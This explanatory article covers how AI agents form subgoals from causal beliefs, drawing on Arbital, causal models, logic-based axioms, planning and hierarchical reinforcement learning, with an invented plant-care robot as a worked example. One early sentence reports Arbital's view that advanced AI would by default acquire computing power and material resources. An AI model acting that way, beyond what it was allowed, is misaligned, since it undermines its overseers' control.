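# Subgoals of AI agents and the causal beliefs they depend on

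## What is a subgoal, and what is a causal belief?

A subgoal is something an agent pursues because it believes that doing so will help achieve a further goal. An agent here is any system that chooses among actions according to their expected results, such as a person, a household robot or a program that books flights. Subgoals matter in artificial intelligence because a system that can work out what its goal requires will arrive at them without anyone programming them in, including some that its makers never thought of.

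Arbital's *Instrumental* informally defines a subgoal, or "instrumental goal", as an event E that an agent tries to bring about for the sake of some other goal G. In the entry's example, a person who wants to drink milk needs to drive to the store, which requires being inside the car, which requires opening the car door. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote about AI alignment on the Arbital website between about 2015 and 2017, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. According to Arbital, advanced AI systems can be expected to acquire computing power and material resources by default, since these would help with most simple goals a system could have.

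A goal is a state or event that an agent acts to bring about. A subgoal's parent goal is the further goal it is meant to serve. Driving to the store is the parent goal of being inside the car, which is the parent goal of opening the door. A terminal goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. Drinking the milk may be a terminal goal if the person simply likes milk, or another subgoal if the person drinks it for the calcium.

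Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* distinguishes terminal value, which an event has in itself, from instrumental value, which depends on what the event leads to. Someone who enjoys chocolate can value eating it without considering what happens afterwards, while the value of getting into a car depends on where the car will go. According to the entry, this is why adding up the instrumental values of events gives no meaningful total. If a glass of milk is worth 1, and the drive and the opened door are each credited with 1 because they lead to the milk, the total is 3 for a single glass. An event can have both kinds of value, as when someone who likes driving values the drive itself as well as the milk it leads to.

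In the informal definition, "in order to" can refer to how the world works or to how the agent thinks it works, and Arbital allows for both when it makes instrumental value depend on an event's "real or expected future". Whether something is a subgoal depends on the agent's beliefs about what causes what, and these can be wrong or incomplete. Suppose that the store closed last week and the driver has not heard. Driving there will produce no milk, yet it is still the driver's subgoal, because the driver is doing it for the sake of the milk. Suppose also that a neighbour has left a bottle of milk on the doorstep. Opening the front door would give the driver milk, but it is not a subgoal if the driver does not know about the bottle.

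### Causal models and interventions

A causal model represents which variables influence which, and how, so it can be used to predict what would happen if one of them were changed. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a lamp is on or how much rain fell. The simplest way to show a causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

Suppose a causal diagram has one arrow from smoking to yellow fingers and another from smoking to lung cancer, with no arrow between yellow fingers and lung cancer. Somebody who sees yellow fingers can predict a higher risk of cancer, because the stains are a sign of smoking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this example to point out that washing the stains off doesn't change the risk. A person who believes this diagram and wants to avoid lung cancer can therefore have giving up smoking as a subgoal,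 but not having clean fingers.

Washing the fingers is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. One equation makes the flame depend on the gas level and the igniter, and another makes the meat depend on the flame. With the gas at its highest setting of 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose somebody then sets the flame to 1 by other means. To work out the result, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leaves every other equation alone. On the diagram, this amounts to "breaking the arrows" that point into the flame. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the intervention changes only what the flame influences.

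Observing a variable and intervening on it can lead to different probabilities. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, describe a garden sprinkler that is on 30% of the time. When it is on, the grass always becomes green, and when it is off, the grass becomes green 30% of the time. The grass is therefore green in 51% of cases (0.30 with the sprinkler on, plus 0.70 × 0.30 with it off). An observer who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59% (0.30 divided by 0.51). If somebody instead sprays the lawn with green paint, that probability remains 30%, whereas turning the sprinkler on makes green grass certain.

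A table of how often each combination of sprinkler and grass occurs would not distinguish these cases. Hammond and colleagues note that the same table fits a model in which the sprinkler influences the grass and a model in which the grass influences the sprinkler, though the two models predict different results from an intervention. The AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* concludes more generally that observational data cannot settle what causes what without experiments or further assumptions. So an agent could predict its surroundings very well and still be wrong about which of its actions would change them.

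### Whose model?

An agent's subjective model is the causal model the agent believes, whether or not it is true, and the objective model is the one that correctly describes the agent's environment. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use the same mathematical object for both. They regard the subjective reading as standard for questions about what an agent intends, but they think the objective reading is more useful to an observer trying to infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour in the actual world.

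An old example from the philosophy of action, which Ward and colleagues retell, shows that the choice of model can change what counts as a subgoal. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the objective model, the pedestrian and the uncle are one person, so the collision brings about what Louis wanted. But they are two people in Louis's own model, where the collision has nothing to do with his plan, so running over the pedestrian was not a subgoal of killing his uncle.

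An agent's subjective model can include uncertainty about which causal diagram is correct. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) formally models an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible causal models and revises those probabilities as it sees the effects of its interventions. A robot's beliefs need not be conscious thoughts, and may be a set of stored numbers from which its program computes the likely result of each action. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) defines an agent's causal beliefs through its preferences. If the agent's rankings of possible interventions satisfy certain axioms, then some combination of a causal model, probabilities and values reproduces those rankings as rankings by expected value. This result is a good reason to treat talk of a machine's causal beliefs as more than a figure of speech, although it applies only to agents whose preferences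 satisfy the axioms.

### An invented example: the plant-care robot

A hypothetical robot looks after one potted plant, and its only decision is whether to water it. The numbers here are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. A healthy plant at the end of the week is worth 1, a dead one is worth 0, and watering subtracts 0.05 for, say, electricity and wear. The plant's health is the robot's terminal goal, and nothing else in the example has value of its own.

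The robot's subjective model is a chain of three variables, with an arrow from watering to moist soil and an arrow from moist soil to the health of the plant. The robot believes that the soil will be moist if it waters and dry if it does not. It also believes that plants come in three kinds, which it cannot tell apart by looking:

| Kind of plant | Believed share | In moist soil | In dry soil |
|---|---|---|---|
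| Thrives anyway | 30% | healthy | healthy |
| Needs moist soil | 50% | healthy | dead |
| Dies anyway | 20% | dead | dead |

If the robot waters, it expects a healthy plant with probability 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, and subtracting 0.05 for watering leaves 0.75. If it does not water, it expects 0.30. It therefore waters, and it does so because it believes that watering will make the soil moist and that moist soil will help the plant. Moist soil is a subgoal, and the plant's health is its parent goal. Moist soil adds to the 0.75 only by making a healthy plant more likely, so the calculation avoids the double counting that Arbital warns about.

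Suppose the robot becomes convinced that the plants in the middle row do just as well in dry soil, so that 80% of plants thrive and 20% die with or without watering. Nothing else changes, including the cost of water, the value of a healthy plant and the actual plant on the windowsill. Watering still has an expected value of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, but leaving the plant alone now has an expected value of 0.80. The robot therefore leaves the plant alone, and moist soil is no longer a subgoal.

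The subgoal also depends on the other arrow, from watering to moist soil. Suppose the robot keeps its original beliefs about plants but now believes that water runs straight through this pot and leaves the soil dry. Watering then has an expected value of 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, compared with 0.30 for doing nothing. The robot still expects more from a plant in moist soil than from one in dry soil, but it knows of no way to make the soil moist, so it does not pursue that state.

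Even a weak belief can lead the robot to water its plant. If the robot believes that a share *q* of plants need moist soil, and is sure that the water will reach the soil, then watering changes the expected value by *q* − 0.05. The robot therefore waters whenever *q* is above 5%. At 50%, watering raises the expected value by 0.45. At 10%, the robot still waters, even though it thinks its plant is quite unlikely to need moist soil.

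People reason the same way about everyday behaviour such as gardening. Ward and colleagues remark that Alice would no longer want to water her plants if they were guaranteed to grow anyway. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green and would probably stop if the grass needed no water. In both cases, the behaviour depends on the effect the gardener thinks it has.

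A cause is direct or indirect only relative to a list of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and a longer list may place a new variable between a cause and its effect. A second robot might have no variable for soil and believe simply that watering keeps half of all plants alive. It would compute the same 0.75 and 0.30 and water just as often, but moist soil could not be one of its subgoals, because nothing in its model represents moist soil. Two agents can therefore behave alike in a given situation and have different subgoals.

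### Waypoints in machine learning

Engineers use "subgoal" in a second sense, from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs with rewards. Long tasks are hard to learn when the reward arrives only at the end, and one remedy is to split the task into segments. *MIRA* (2026), a paper about a learning agent of this type, describes subgoals as intermediate objectives that help the agent progress towards the overall task.

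Subgoals can come from several places. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), an overview of the field, includes an early design in which higher-level "managers" set subgoals for lower-level "workers" and reward them for achieving those subgoals. In other designs, a human specifies the subtasks in advance, or an algorithm searches past experience for bottlenecks, such as a doorway that every route between two rooms must pass through. One method compares successful and failed attempts at a task and gives a high score to states that occur in the successes but not in the failures. States that score above a threshold become subgoals, and the program then learns to reach each one for a separate reward. Because the score measures only association, a state could score well without having helped the program succeed.

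The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical form of the reward. An upper policy (a policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation it may observe) chooses a subgoal *g*. A lower policy acts, and its reward is

*r* = −‖*f*(*s*′) − *g*‖,

where *s*′ is the state that the action led to and *f* translates states into the same terms as the subgoal. In words, the reward is minus the remaining distance to the waypoint. The final task does not appear in the formula. The lower policy can learn to reach the waypoint without any representation of what the waypoint is for, and from its side the waypoint works like a terminal goal.

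A trainer could instead give the plant-care robot a reward of 1 for moist soil and nothing for a healthy plant. Watering would then be worth 0.95 and not watering 0. Moist soil is a subgoal for the trainer, but this robot would keep watering even if it were convinced that its plant thrives in dry soil.

Both senses can apply in one system. Klissarov and colleagues describe agents that plan with a model of their own skills, which predicts where each skill will leave the agent and how much reward it will collect on the way. If such an agent heads for the doorway because its model predicts that the doorway leads to the room with the reward, the doorway is both a waypoint and a subgoal in the sense that depends on belief. An upper policy that learned only by trial and error to send the lower one to the doorway may contain no such prediction.

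## How do logic and planning define a subgoal?

Logic and automated planning both derive subgoals from an explicit list of causes and effects. Jerry Hobbs and Andrew Gordon give a detailed logical account in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (2010). They wanted to write down the inferences people make about their own and others' goals so that a computer could make them too, and they stress that their subject is how people think they think. The paper is part of a larger project, whose later book version has 1,400 axioms, according to its publisher, Cambridge University Press.

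### From a wanted effect to a wanted cause

Hobbs and Gordon use "eventuality" for any state or event, whether it is real or merely possible. In the formulas below, which put their axioms into standard logical notation, goal(e2, a) means that agent a has eventuality e2 as a goal, ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". They build their main axiom in steps, beginning with a rough version:

`goal(e2, a) ∧ cause(e1, e2) → goal(e1, a)`

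If an agent has e2 as a goal, and e1 causes e2, then the agent also has e1 as a goal. Flipping a switch causes a light to go on, so somebody who wants the light on wants to flip the switch. The trouble is that this rule gives agents goals they could not know about. The person with an undiscovered bottle of milk on the doorstep would have opening the front door as a goal. Hobbs and Gordon therefore add a belief:

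`goal(e2, a) ∧ cause′(e0, e1, e2) ∧ believe(a, e0) → goal(e1, a)`

Without the prime mark, cause(e1, e2) asserts that e1 causes e2. The primed formula only gives that state of affairs a name, e0, without asserting that it is real. The agent has to believe e0, but e0 can be false, and Hobbs and Gordon point out that the agent may still adopt e1 as a goal. The driver heading for the closed store fits this version of the rule.

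Their earlier paper, *Encoding Knowledge of Commonsense Psychology* (2005), is less clear on this point. In the prose, the agent "believes" in the causal link, but the formula uses "know" instead. The paper takes knowledge to entail justified true belief, so if the formula is read literally, a false belief could never produce a subgoal.

The next step in the 2010 paper concerns the wants themselves:

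`goal′(g2, e2, a) ∧ cause′(e0, e1, e2) ∧ believe(a, e0) → ∃g1 [goal′(g1, e1, a) ∧ cause(g2, g1)]`

Here g2 is the agent's wanting e2, g1 is the agent's wanting e1, and ∃ means "there is". Wanting the end causes the agent to want the means. Hobbs and Gordon note that this is the reverse of the physical causation, since flipping the switch causes the light to come on, but wanting the light on causes the agent to want to flip the switch. The new clause distinguishes someone who drives to get milk from someone who wanted to go for a drive anyway.

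The belief also helps to cause the new want, but Hobbs and Gordon think people would not normally name it as the cause. Asked why they want the means, people mention the end. (The 2010 paper prints this little exchange with e1 and e2 the wrong way round. Hobbs and Gordon's *Axiomatizing Complex Concepts from Fundamentals*, which repeats the same axioms, has it right.)

The finished axiom adds the word "subgoal" and a default clause:

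`goal′(g2, e2, a) ∧ cause′(e0, e1, e2) ∧ believe(a, e0) ∧ etc → ∃g1 [goal′(g1, e1, a) ∧ cause(g2, g1) ∧ subgoal(e1, e2, a)]`

The term "etc" stands for unlisted conditions. It makes the rule hold only by default, because there may be several ways to reach a goal and the agent need not choose this one. In the reasoning method that Hobbs and Gordon have in mind, a program can only assume an "etc" condition, never prove it, and may have to withdraw the conclusion when it learns more.

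### Causes, enabling conditions and causal complexes

Flipping a switch lights a room only if the bulb is intact, the wiring connects it to the switch, and the city has power. Hobbs and Gordon use "causal complex" for the set of all the states and events that together bring about an effect. If every state in the set holds and every event occurs, the effect follows. Every member must also be relevant, so removing any one leaves a set that is no longer a causal complex for that effect.

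Most members of a causal complex are normally in place already. The intact bulb and the working power supply "enable" the light, and the "cause" is whatever one could not take for granted, usually the flip of the switch. This distinction depends on context. In their background chapter *Causality* (unrelated to the work of the same title by Hammond and colleagues), the two authors concede that gravity can be the cause of a desk staying on the floor, even though everyone takes gravity for granted. They suggest that a cause may be whatever is in question at the time.

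The chapter also explains why it does not define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. In the film *Gosford Park*, a woman poisons a man because she knows that their son is about to kill him. The son then stabs the body, thinking that his father is asleep. The poison killed the man, even though he would have died without it. The causal complex that produced his death therefore includes the poisoning but not the stabbing.

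Strictly, a condition enables an effect only if it belongs to every causal complex for that effect, so the effect cannot occur without it. The 2005 paper therefore has agents adopt believed enabling conditions as goals outright, but adopt believed causes only by default, because an agent can choose between causes.

"Generate" is a different relation, in which one event amounts to another. If Pat flies to Toronto, Pat thereby goes to Toronto. The flight and the going are the same event, so one doesn't cause or enable the other. Since the axioms derive subgoals only from causes and enabling conditions, flying does not seem to count as a subgoal of going to Toronto.

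Hobbs and Gordon state what follows when e1 is a subgoal of e2. The agent has both as goals, and there is a set s that the agent believes to be a causal complex for e2 with e1 as a member. The printed axiom mistakenly has member′(e4, e2, s), which puts the goal e2 in the set instead of the subgoal e1, and the line-by-line explanation beneath it repeats the error. Taken literally, the axiom would require the agent to believe that the goal is among its own causes, and would require no belief connecting e1 with e2. The sentence that introduces the axiom describes the subgoal as being in the causal complex, and *Axiomatizing Complex Concepts from Fundamentals* prints the same axiom with e1, so the correction is safe.

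The last axiom of the group is transitivity:

`subgoal(e1, e2, a) ∧ subgoal(e2, e3, a) → subgoal(e1, e3, a)`

In the milk example, opening the car door is therefore a subgoal of driving to the store as well as of being inside the car. Hobbs and Gordon give this transitivity axiom no default clause, although in their theory causation is transitive only by default.

### Trying, failing and getting lucky

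An agent can have a subgoal without acting on it. Hobbs and Gordon define trying to achieve a goal as carrying out one of its subgoals because it is a subgoal. For example, a student who wants to pass a course may have studying for the final exam as a subgoal. If the student studies because it will help them pass, they are trying to pass.

The "because" excludes accidents. Suppose Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a grocery store, not knowing that Chris is shopping there. The drive is part of a causal complex that leads to their meeting, but Pat was not trying to meet Chris.

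An agent succeeds when its attempt causes the goal to come about, and fails when it tries and the goal does not come about. In Hobbs and Gordon's example, a student studies for the final, scores zero, and passes the course anyway because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. By these definitions the student neither succeeded nor failed but "lucked out", because the attempt did not cause the pass.

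These definitions apply to each kind of plant in the plant-care robot's table. When the robot waters its plant to keep it healthy, it is trying, whichever kind of plant it has. The robot believes there is a 50% chance that the plant needs moist soil, in which case the watering saves it and the robot succeeds. If the plant dies anyway (20%), the robot fails. If the plant thrives anyway (30%), the robot gets lucky, because the watering is not part of any causal complex for the plant's health. The robot therefore expects an 80% chance of a healthy plant if it waters, of which 50 percentage points are success and 30 are luck.

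An agent is trying to achieve a goal if it acts because it believes the action will help, but it succeeds only if the action works. For example, a driver going to a store for milk, unaware that it is closed, is still trying to get milk.

### Does every believed cause become a goal?

Without the default clause, somebody who wants a lit room and believes that a switch, a candle or burning curtains would each light it would have all three as goals. The clause avoids this result by leaving open which of the three become goals, since Hobbs and Gordon do not list what "etc" contains. It has to cover the agent's choice between alternatives, the drawbacks of each, and conflicts with the agent's other goals.

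Suppose the plant-care robot's penalty for watering is 0.60 instead of 0.05. Watering now has an expected value of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, compared with 0.30 for doing nothing, so the robot leaves the plant alone. Its goal and causal beliefs have not changed, so the axiom can represent this difference only in "etc". The axiom is therefore better for explaining why an agent has a subgoal than for predicting which subgoals it will adopt.

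Weak beliefs are also a problem. The robot will water a plant that has only a 10% chance of needing moist soil, but it would be odd to say the robot *believes* watering will keep this plant healthy. Hobbs and Gordon's causality chapter has a looser relation, "tends to cause", for a cause when the rest of its causal complex is likely to be in place. At 10%, the rest is unlikely to be in place, so this relation does not apply. Another variant attaches the likelihood to the causal link and could describe this case, but the goal axioms do not use it.

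Hobbs and Gordon also count some states as goals even if the agent doesn't act to bring them about. They describe having a goal as wanting something, and they allow goals that the agent could not directly achieve through any action. By their axiom, the robot that thinks water runs straight through its pot would still have moist soil as a goal, though it does nothing about it. They add that a *successful* plan must end in actions that the agent can perform or in events that will happen anyway. For example, two people can start a car by pushing it to the top of a hill, because it will then roll down the other side without them.

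### Subgoals in planning programs

A planning program must produce a complete plan, so it has to settle much of what "etc" leaves open. The classic design is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can take place, and by the conditions the action makes true or false. In Hobbs and Gordon's terms, the preconditions are enabling conditions and the action is the cause.

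A program that plans backwards looks for an action that would achieve the goal and takes that action's unmet preconditions as subgoals. It keeps working back in this way until it reaches subgoals that it has already achieved. *Goal Regression*, a paper by the philosopher John Pollock, traces the basic idea back at least to Aristotle.

In the logical account, Hobbs and Gordon's rule for enabling conditions implies that anyone who wants the light on also has an intact bulb as a goal, even if the bulb is already intact. A planner adopts that subgoal only if its model lists the bulb as broken, because it counts only unmet conditions as subgoals.

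To see a chain of subgoals form, give the plant-care robot a watering can and a sink across the room. To keep the example simple, the robot is now certain that its plant needs moist soil. It starts beside the plant with an empty can, and its model contains five steps:

| Step | Must hold before | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant drinks | moist soil | healthy plant | |
| Pour | at plant, full can | moist soil | full can |
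| Fill can | at sink | full can | |
| Go to sink | at plant | at sink | at plant |
| Go to plant | at sink | at plant | at sink |

The plant's drinking is an event that happens by itself once the soil is moist. If *G* is the set of conditions that the robot wants to hold after a step, and the step makes at least one of them true and none of them false, then the set that must hold before the step is

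*G*′ = (*G* − what the step makes true) ∪ what must hold before the step,

where ∪ joins two sets. The robot begins with {healthy plant}. Working back through the plant's drinking gives {moist soil}, and working back through pouring gives {at plant, full can}. The robot is at the plant now, but its can is empty and the sink is elsewhere. Working back through going to the plant gives {at sink, full can}, then through filling the can {at sink}, and then through going to the sink {at plant}. That last condition already holds, so the chain is complete. Read in the other direction, it is a plan: go to the sink, fill the can, return to the plant, pour, and let the plant drink.

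A partial-order planner reaches the same plan by leaving the order of the steps open until something forces a decision and keeping a list of causal links. Each link records that one step supplies a condition a later step needs. For example, filling the can supplies "full can" to pouring. The planner also checks whether any other step could undo the condition in between.

In this example, the planner might first use the robot's starting position to supply "at plant" for pouring. Going to the sink would break that link. The planner cannot put the trip before the start, and it cannot put it after the pouring because the robot has to fill its can first. It therefore has to add a return trip, and being at the plant becomes a subgoal even though the robot started there.

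Causal links show what each condition in a plan is for. Moist soil is linked to the plant's drinking, so the plan shows its parent goal. The empty can left after pouring isn't linked to anything, so it is only a side effect.

The planner's model determines what counts as a subgoal. If the water supply has failed but the model does not include the failure, a full can is still a subgoal.

The same causal model can still allow different choices of subgoals. In *Using subgoals to reduce the descriptive complexity of probabilistic inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2014) propose that subgoals mainly serve to simplify learning and planning, by guiding the agent towards more compact programs for controlling its behaviour. On this view, an agent with little computing power might break a journey into stages that a more powerful agent would plan as a whole. Their results are preliminary, but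 the proposal explains why an agent singles out some steps on a route and not others, which causal beliefs alone do not explain.

### Subgoals from a learned model

The hypothetical plant-care robot's table was written by hand. Other programs learn their causal model first and derive subgoals from it. *Beyond the Rational Player* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2013) describes one that plays Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. The program watches an instructor play and tracks how quantities change in response to actions and to one another. It uses these observations to build a qualitative model, which records whether one quantity raises or lowers another but not by how much.

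The program then turns this network of influences into a network of goals, from the top down. If the food produced on a city's land raises the city's food supply, the goal of maximising that supply creates a subgoal of maximising food production on the land. The program learned from instructions in natural language that food production depends on irrigation, so irrigating becomes a further subgoal. Some subgoals only help the program reach a goal sooner. The player acquires a technology by completing research, and a higher science rate speeds up the research, so raising the science rate is a subgoal of acquiring the technology.

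Hinrichs and Forbus store the finished network because recomputing it for every decision was too slow; looking up a stored subgoal was about 36 to 250 times faster. A player has 72 legal actions on the first turn and typically more than 300 after 150 turns. To choose among them, the program searches down from its highest goals until it finds a goal that an available action would serve. The program may not know how to act on every influence in the network, and a mistaken influence learned from the demonstration could become a subgoal just as a correct one would.

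An agent can reduce such mistakes by experimenting. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a simple game in which a craftsman must collect wood and stone to make a pickaxe and is rewarded only for the pickaxe. He knows which items exist but not which ones help him obtain others. After learning to gather wood and stone, he picks one, say stone. In many rounds of play, he obtains stone and then acts at random to see whether he can now obtain anything new. Stone alone leads to nothing. After he adds wood to the experiment, he discovers that the pickaxe needs both, and he practises making it.

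Khorasani and colleagues treat obtaining an item as an intervention. They assume that the agent keeps an item once it has it, so from then on the item's variable stays fixed whatever else happens. To decide which item to experiment with next, the agent can use an estimate of each item's causal effect on the final goal. In the simplest case, this is

effect = E[final goal | do(item = 1)] − E[final goal | do(item = 0)],

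where E is the expected value and "do" marks an intervention. For the original plant-care robot, the effect of moist soil on a healthy plant is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, which is exactly the share of plants that it believes need moist soil. An alternative rule picks items that appear to lie on the cheapest path to the goal.

Choosing experiments this way can greatly reduce training. If *n* items form a tree in which each leads to *b* others, the training needed grows no faster than *b* log² *n* with targeted choices and at least as fast as *bn*² with random ones. For 100 items, log² *n* is about 21 and *n*² is 10,000, though the bounds omit constant factors. The advantage is smaller in the random networks that Khorasani and colleagues also analyse, where the upper bound for targeted choices is *n*^(4/3 + 2*c*/3) log *n* and the lower bound for random ones is *n*², with *c* between 0 and 1 and lower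 for sparser networks. Both results assume that the agent infers causes from its experiments without error.

In practice, it does make mistakes. Khorasani and colleagues compared their causal discovery method with an older one by counting the wrong links in each learned model. Theirs had 12.3 errors on average, and the older method had 19.8:

| Method | Missing links | False links | Total errors |
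|---|---|---|---|
| Khorasani and colleagues | 6.0 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| Older method | 4.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 |

A missing link is a cause the agent does not know about, and a false link is a belief that one item helps to obtain another when it does not. The new method has slightly more missing links but far fewer false links, which could send the agent after useless items. Even a perfect learner could not recover every link. For example, if the agent can never hold one item without already holding another, it may be unable to tell whether both matter.

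In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, every variant of the new method learned to reach the final goal faster than the earlier methods that Khorasani and colleagues tested. One variant chose its experiments at random, so targeting experiments cannot account for the whole improvement. When the researchers kept the random choice and changed only the causal discovery method, the agent with the more accurate causal model learned faster.

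Delays make causes harder to find. A robot that checks its plant an hour after watering might conclude that water does nothing, even though the plant recovers two days later. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an agent that learns what causes what and how long each effect tends to take. In each round, the agent experiments with the subgoals it can already achieve, looks for effects at several time lags, estimates how the delays vary, and trains a separate policy for each new subgoal. It stops when its chain of causes reaches the target task.

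Zhao and colleagues report that this agent clearly outperformed the alternatives in two game-like environments with random delays of up to 4 or 8 steps. A simplified version still worked in one of them with delays of up to 30 steps. Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent can observe every relevant variable and that no hidden factor influences two of them. The owner of a real plant could not guarantee both conditions, as a game's designer can.

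A subgoal chosen by a causal measure is not always tied to a parent goal. The method in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guides exploration by using as subgoals the states in which the agent's actions most affect its future path. A junction in a maze would be an example. The junction is only a waypoint until a task gives the agent reason to believe that the junction leads to a reward.

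## Is a subgoal anything more than a belief about what leads to what?

For Hobbs and Gordon, wanting an end causes an agent to want the means, so an agent that adopts a subgoal gains a second want. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes an agent that needs only the first want and some beliefs. Yudkowsky defines a "cleanly causal goal system" as one that can be viewed as containing only decisions, supergoals (his word for terminal goals) and beliefs. A subgoal in such a system is a belief that one event will lead to another, and the subgoal's desirability is its "leads-to-supergoal-ness".

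The belief gives an agent a subgoal only if the agent also has a relevant terminal goal. A robot that cares nothing for plants can believe that moist soil keeps them healthy and still have no reason to water them. In Yudkowsky's view, an agent with both the terminal goal and the belief needs nothing else to have the subgoal.

Philosophers of mind debate a similar claim about people. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, examines the thesis that an instrumental desire consists at least partly of the desire and the means-end belief that explain it. Michael Smith is its most prominent defender. On this thesis, wanting to flip a switch consists at least partly of wanting light and believing that the switch will produce it. If the desire to flip the switch consists only of these two parts, it cannot outlast either one. If it is instead a separate desire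 caused by the desire for light, as in Hobbs and Gordon's axiom, it could in principle remain after the desire for light had gone.

### How desirability flows backwards

In Yudkowsky's example, a mind assigns a desirability of 23.75 to an event A and 8.94 to A not happening, a difference of 14.81. If another event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the mind later lowers A's desirability to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and E's desirability to 8.35. Nobody has to adjust E separately, because its desirability depends entirely on how desirable A is and how likely E is to lead to A.

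The multiplication is valid only if A will not happen without E. If A might happen anyway, only the difference that E makes counts, so moist soil is worth 0.50 to the plant-care robot, not 0.80.

Suppose programmers are building an AI to benefit people, and they want it to concentrate on improving itself first. Yudkowsky says they should ask themselves why they want this. If the reason is that a more capable AI could later do more good, they should give the AI that belief. When the AI cannot see the connection for itself, they can tell it that self-improvement leads to benefits for people. This changes what the AI believes without changing its terminal goal. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a mistake to make self-improvement a second terminal goal with a large value of its own.

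The two designs behave differently when self-improvement would not help anyone. An AI with two terminal goals has to weigh them against each other and might choose self-improvement anyway. In the cleanly causal design, useless self-improvement is not desirable at all, so it does not compete with the terminal goal.

Since actions depend on goals and beliefs together, different goals can produce the same action. A mind that wants a wet sponge will put the sponge in water if it knows that water wets sponges. A mind that wants a burnt sponge will do the same if it believes that water burns sponges.

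### When each link holds but the chain fails

If C usually leads to B, and B usually leads to A, then C usually leads to A as well, but this inference can fail. Yudkowsky points out that most instances of C could lead to B, and most instances of B to A, without any instance of C leading to A.

The plant-care robot can illustrate this with some new invented numbers. Suppose it has kept records on 101 pots. It watered 91 of them from the tap and the other ten with salty water left over from cooking pasta:

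| Water used | Pots | Moist soil | Healthy plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| Pasta water | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Suppose pouring pasta water (C) made the soil moist (B) in nine pots out of ten, and 90 out of 100 pots whose soil became moist had healthy plants (A). A robot that multiplied the two probabilities would give pasta water a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of producing a healthy plant, but all ten plants that were given pasta water died.

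The correct calculation is

P(A | C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B and C) + P(not B | C) × P(A | not B and C) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0,

where P(A | C) is the probability of A given C. The robot's mistake was to use the 90% figure for moist soil in general when it needed the figure for soil moistened with pasta water, which is zero. The two figures would be equal only if it made no difference to the plant how the soil became moist.

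In Yudkowsky's terms, B and C are categories, and categories have exceptions. Ten pots had moist soil but a dead plant, and nine of these exceptions were the pots moistened with pasta water. A good reasoner would therefore not predict that pasta water leads to healthy plants. Desirability in a cleanly causal system is this kind of prediction, so moist soil gets its desirability from the healthy plant, but pouring pasta water gets none from moist soil. Hobbs and Gordon's transitivity axiom has no exception for such cases.

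### A decision system without subgoals

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay from 2007, Yudkowsky goes further and describes an ideal decision system in which subgoals do not appear at all. It has four parts, which he illustrates with a person deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | sister lives; sister dies |
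| Possible actions | give penicillin; don't give it |
| Utility of each outcome | lives: 1; dies: 0 |
| Probability of each outcome, given each action | with penicillin: lives 0.9, dies 0.1; without: lives 0.3, dies 0.7 |

The system computes the expected utility of each action by multiplying the utility of every outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome).

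Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the system chooses penicillin.

An agent assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Yudkowsky uses this difference against the argument that everybody is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only because it makes her happy. When someone objects that a mother might die to save her son, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. But her choice shows only that the action had the highest expected utility for her, not which outcome she wanted. That outcome may well have been that her son lived.

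The formal system also avoids a problem with defining a terminal value as something desirable whatever its consequences. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her sibling would not give her the penicillin, but it would be odd to conclude that her life was never a terminal value. In the four-part system, "sister lives and the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with its own utility, so no outcome has further consequences.

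Neither the penicillin nor any other intermediate step has utility in this system, because the probabilities connect each action directly to the final outcomes. The system therefore has terminal values, in its utility function, but no instrumental values. In Yudkowsky's example of knocking an apple off a branch with a stone, the system contains the throw and the apple on the ground, but not the stone's flight or its collision with the apple.

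Subgoals reappear when the system has to work out its probabilities, because doing so requires a model of how events lead to other events. If some state B tends to lead to C no matter how B came about, a planner whose goal is C can work back to B and from there to an action, which gives B instrumental value.

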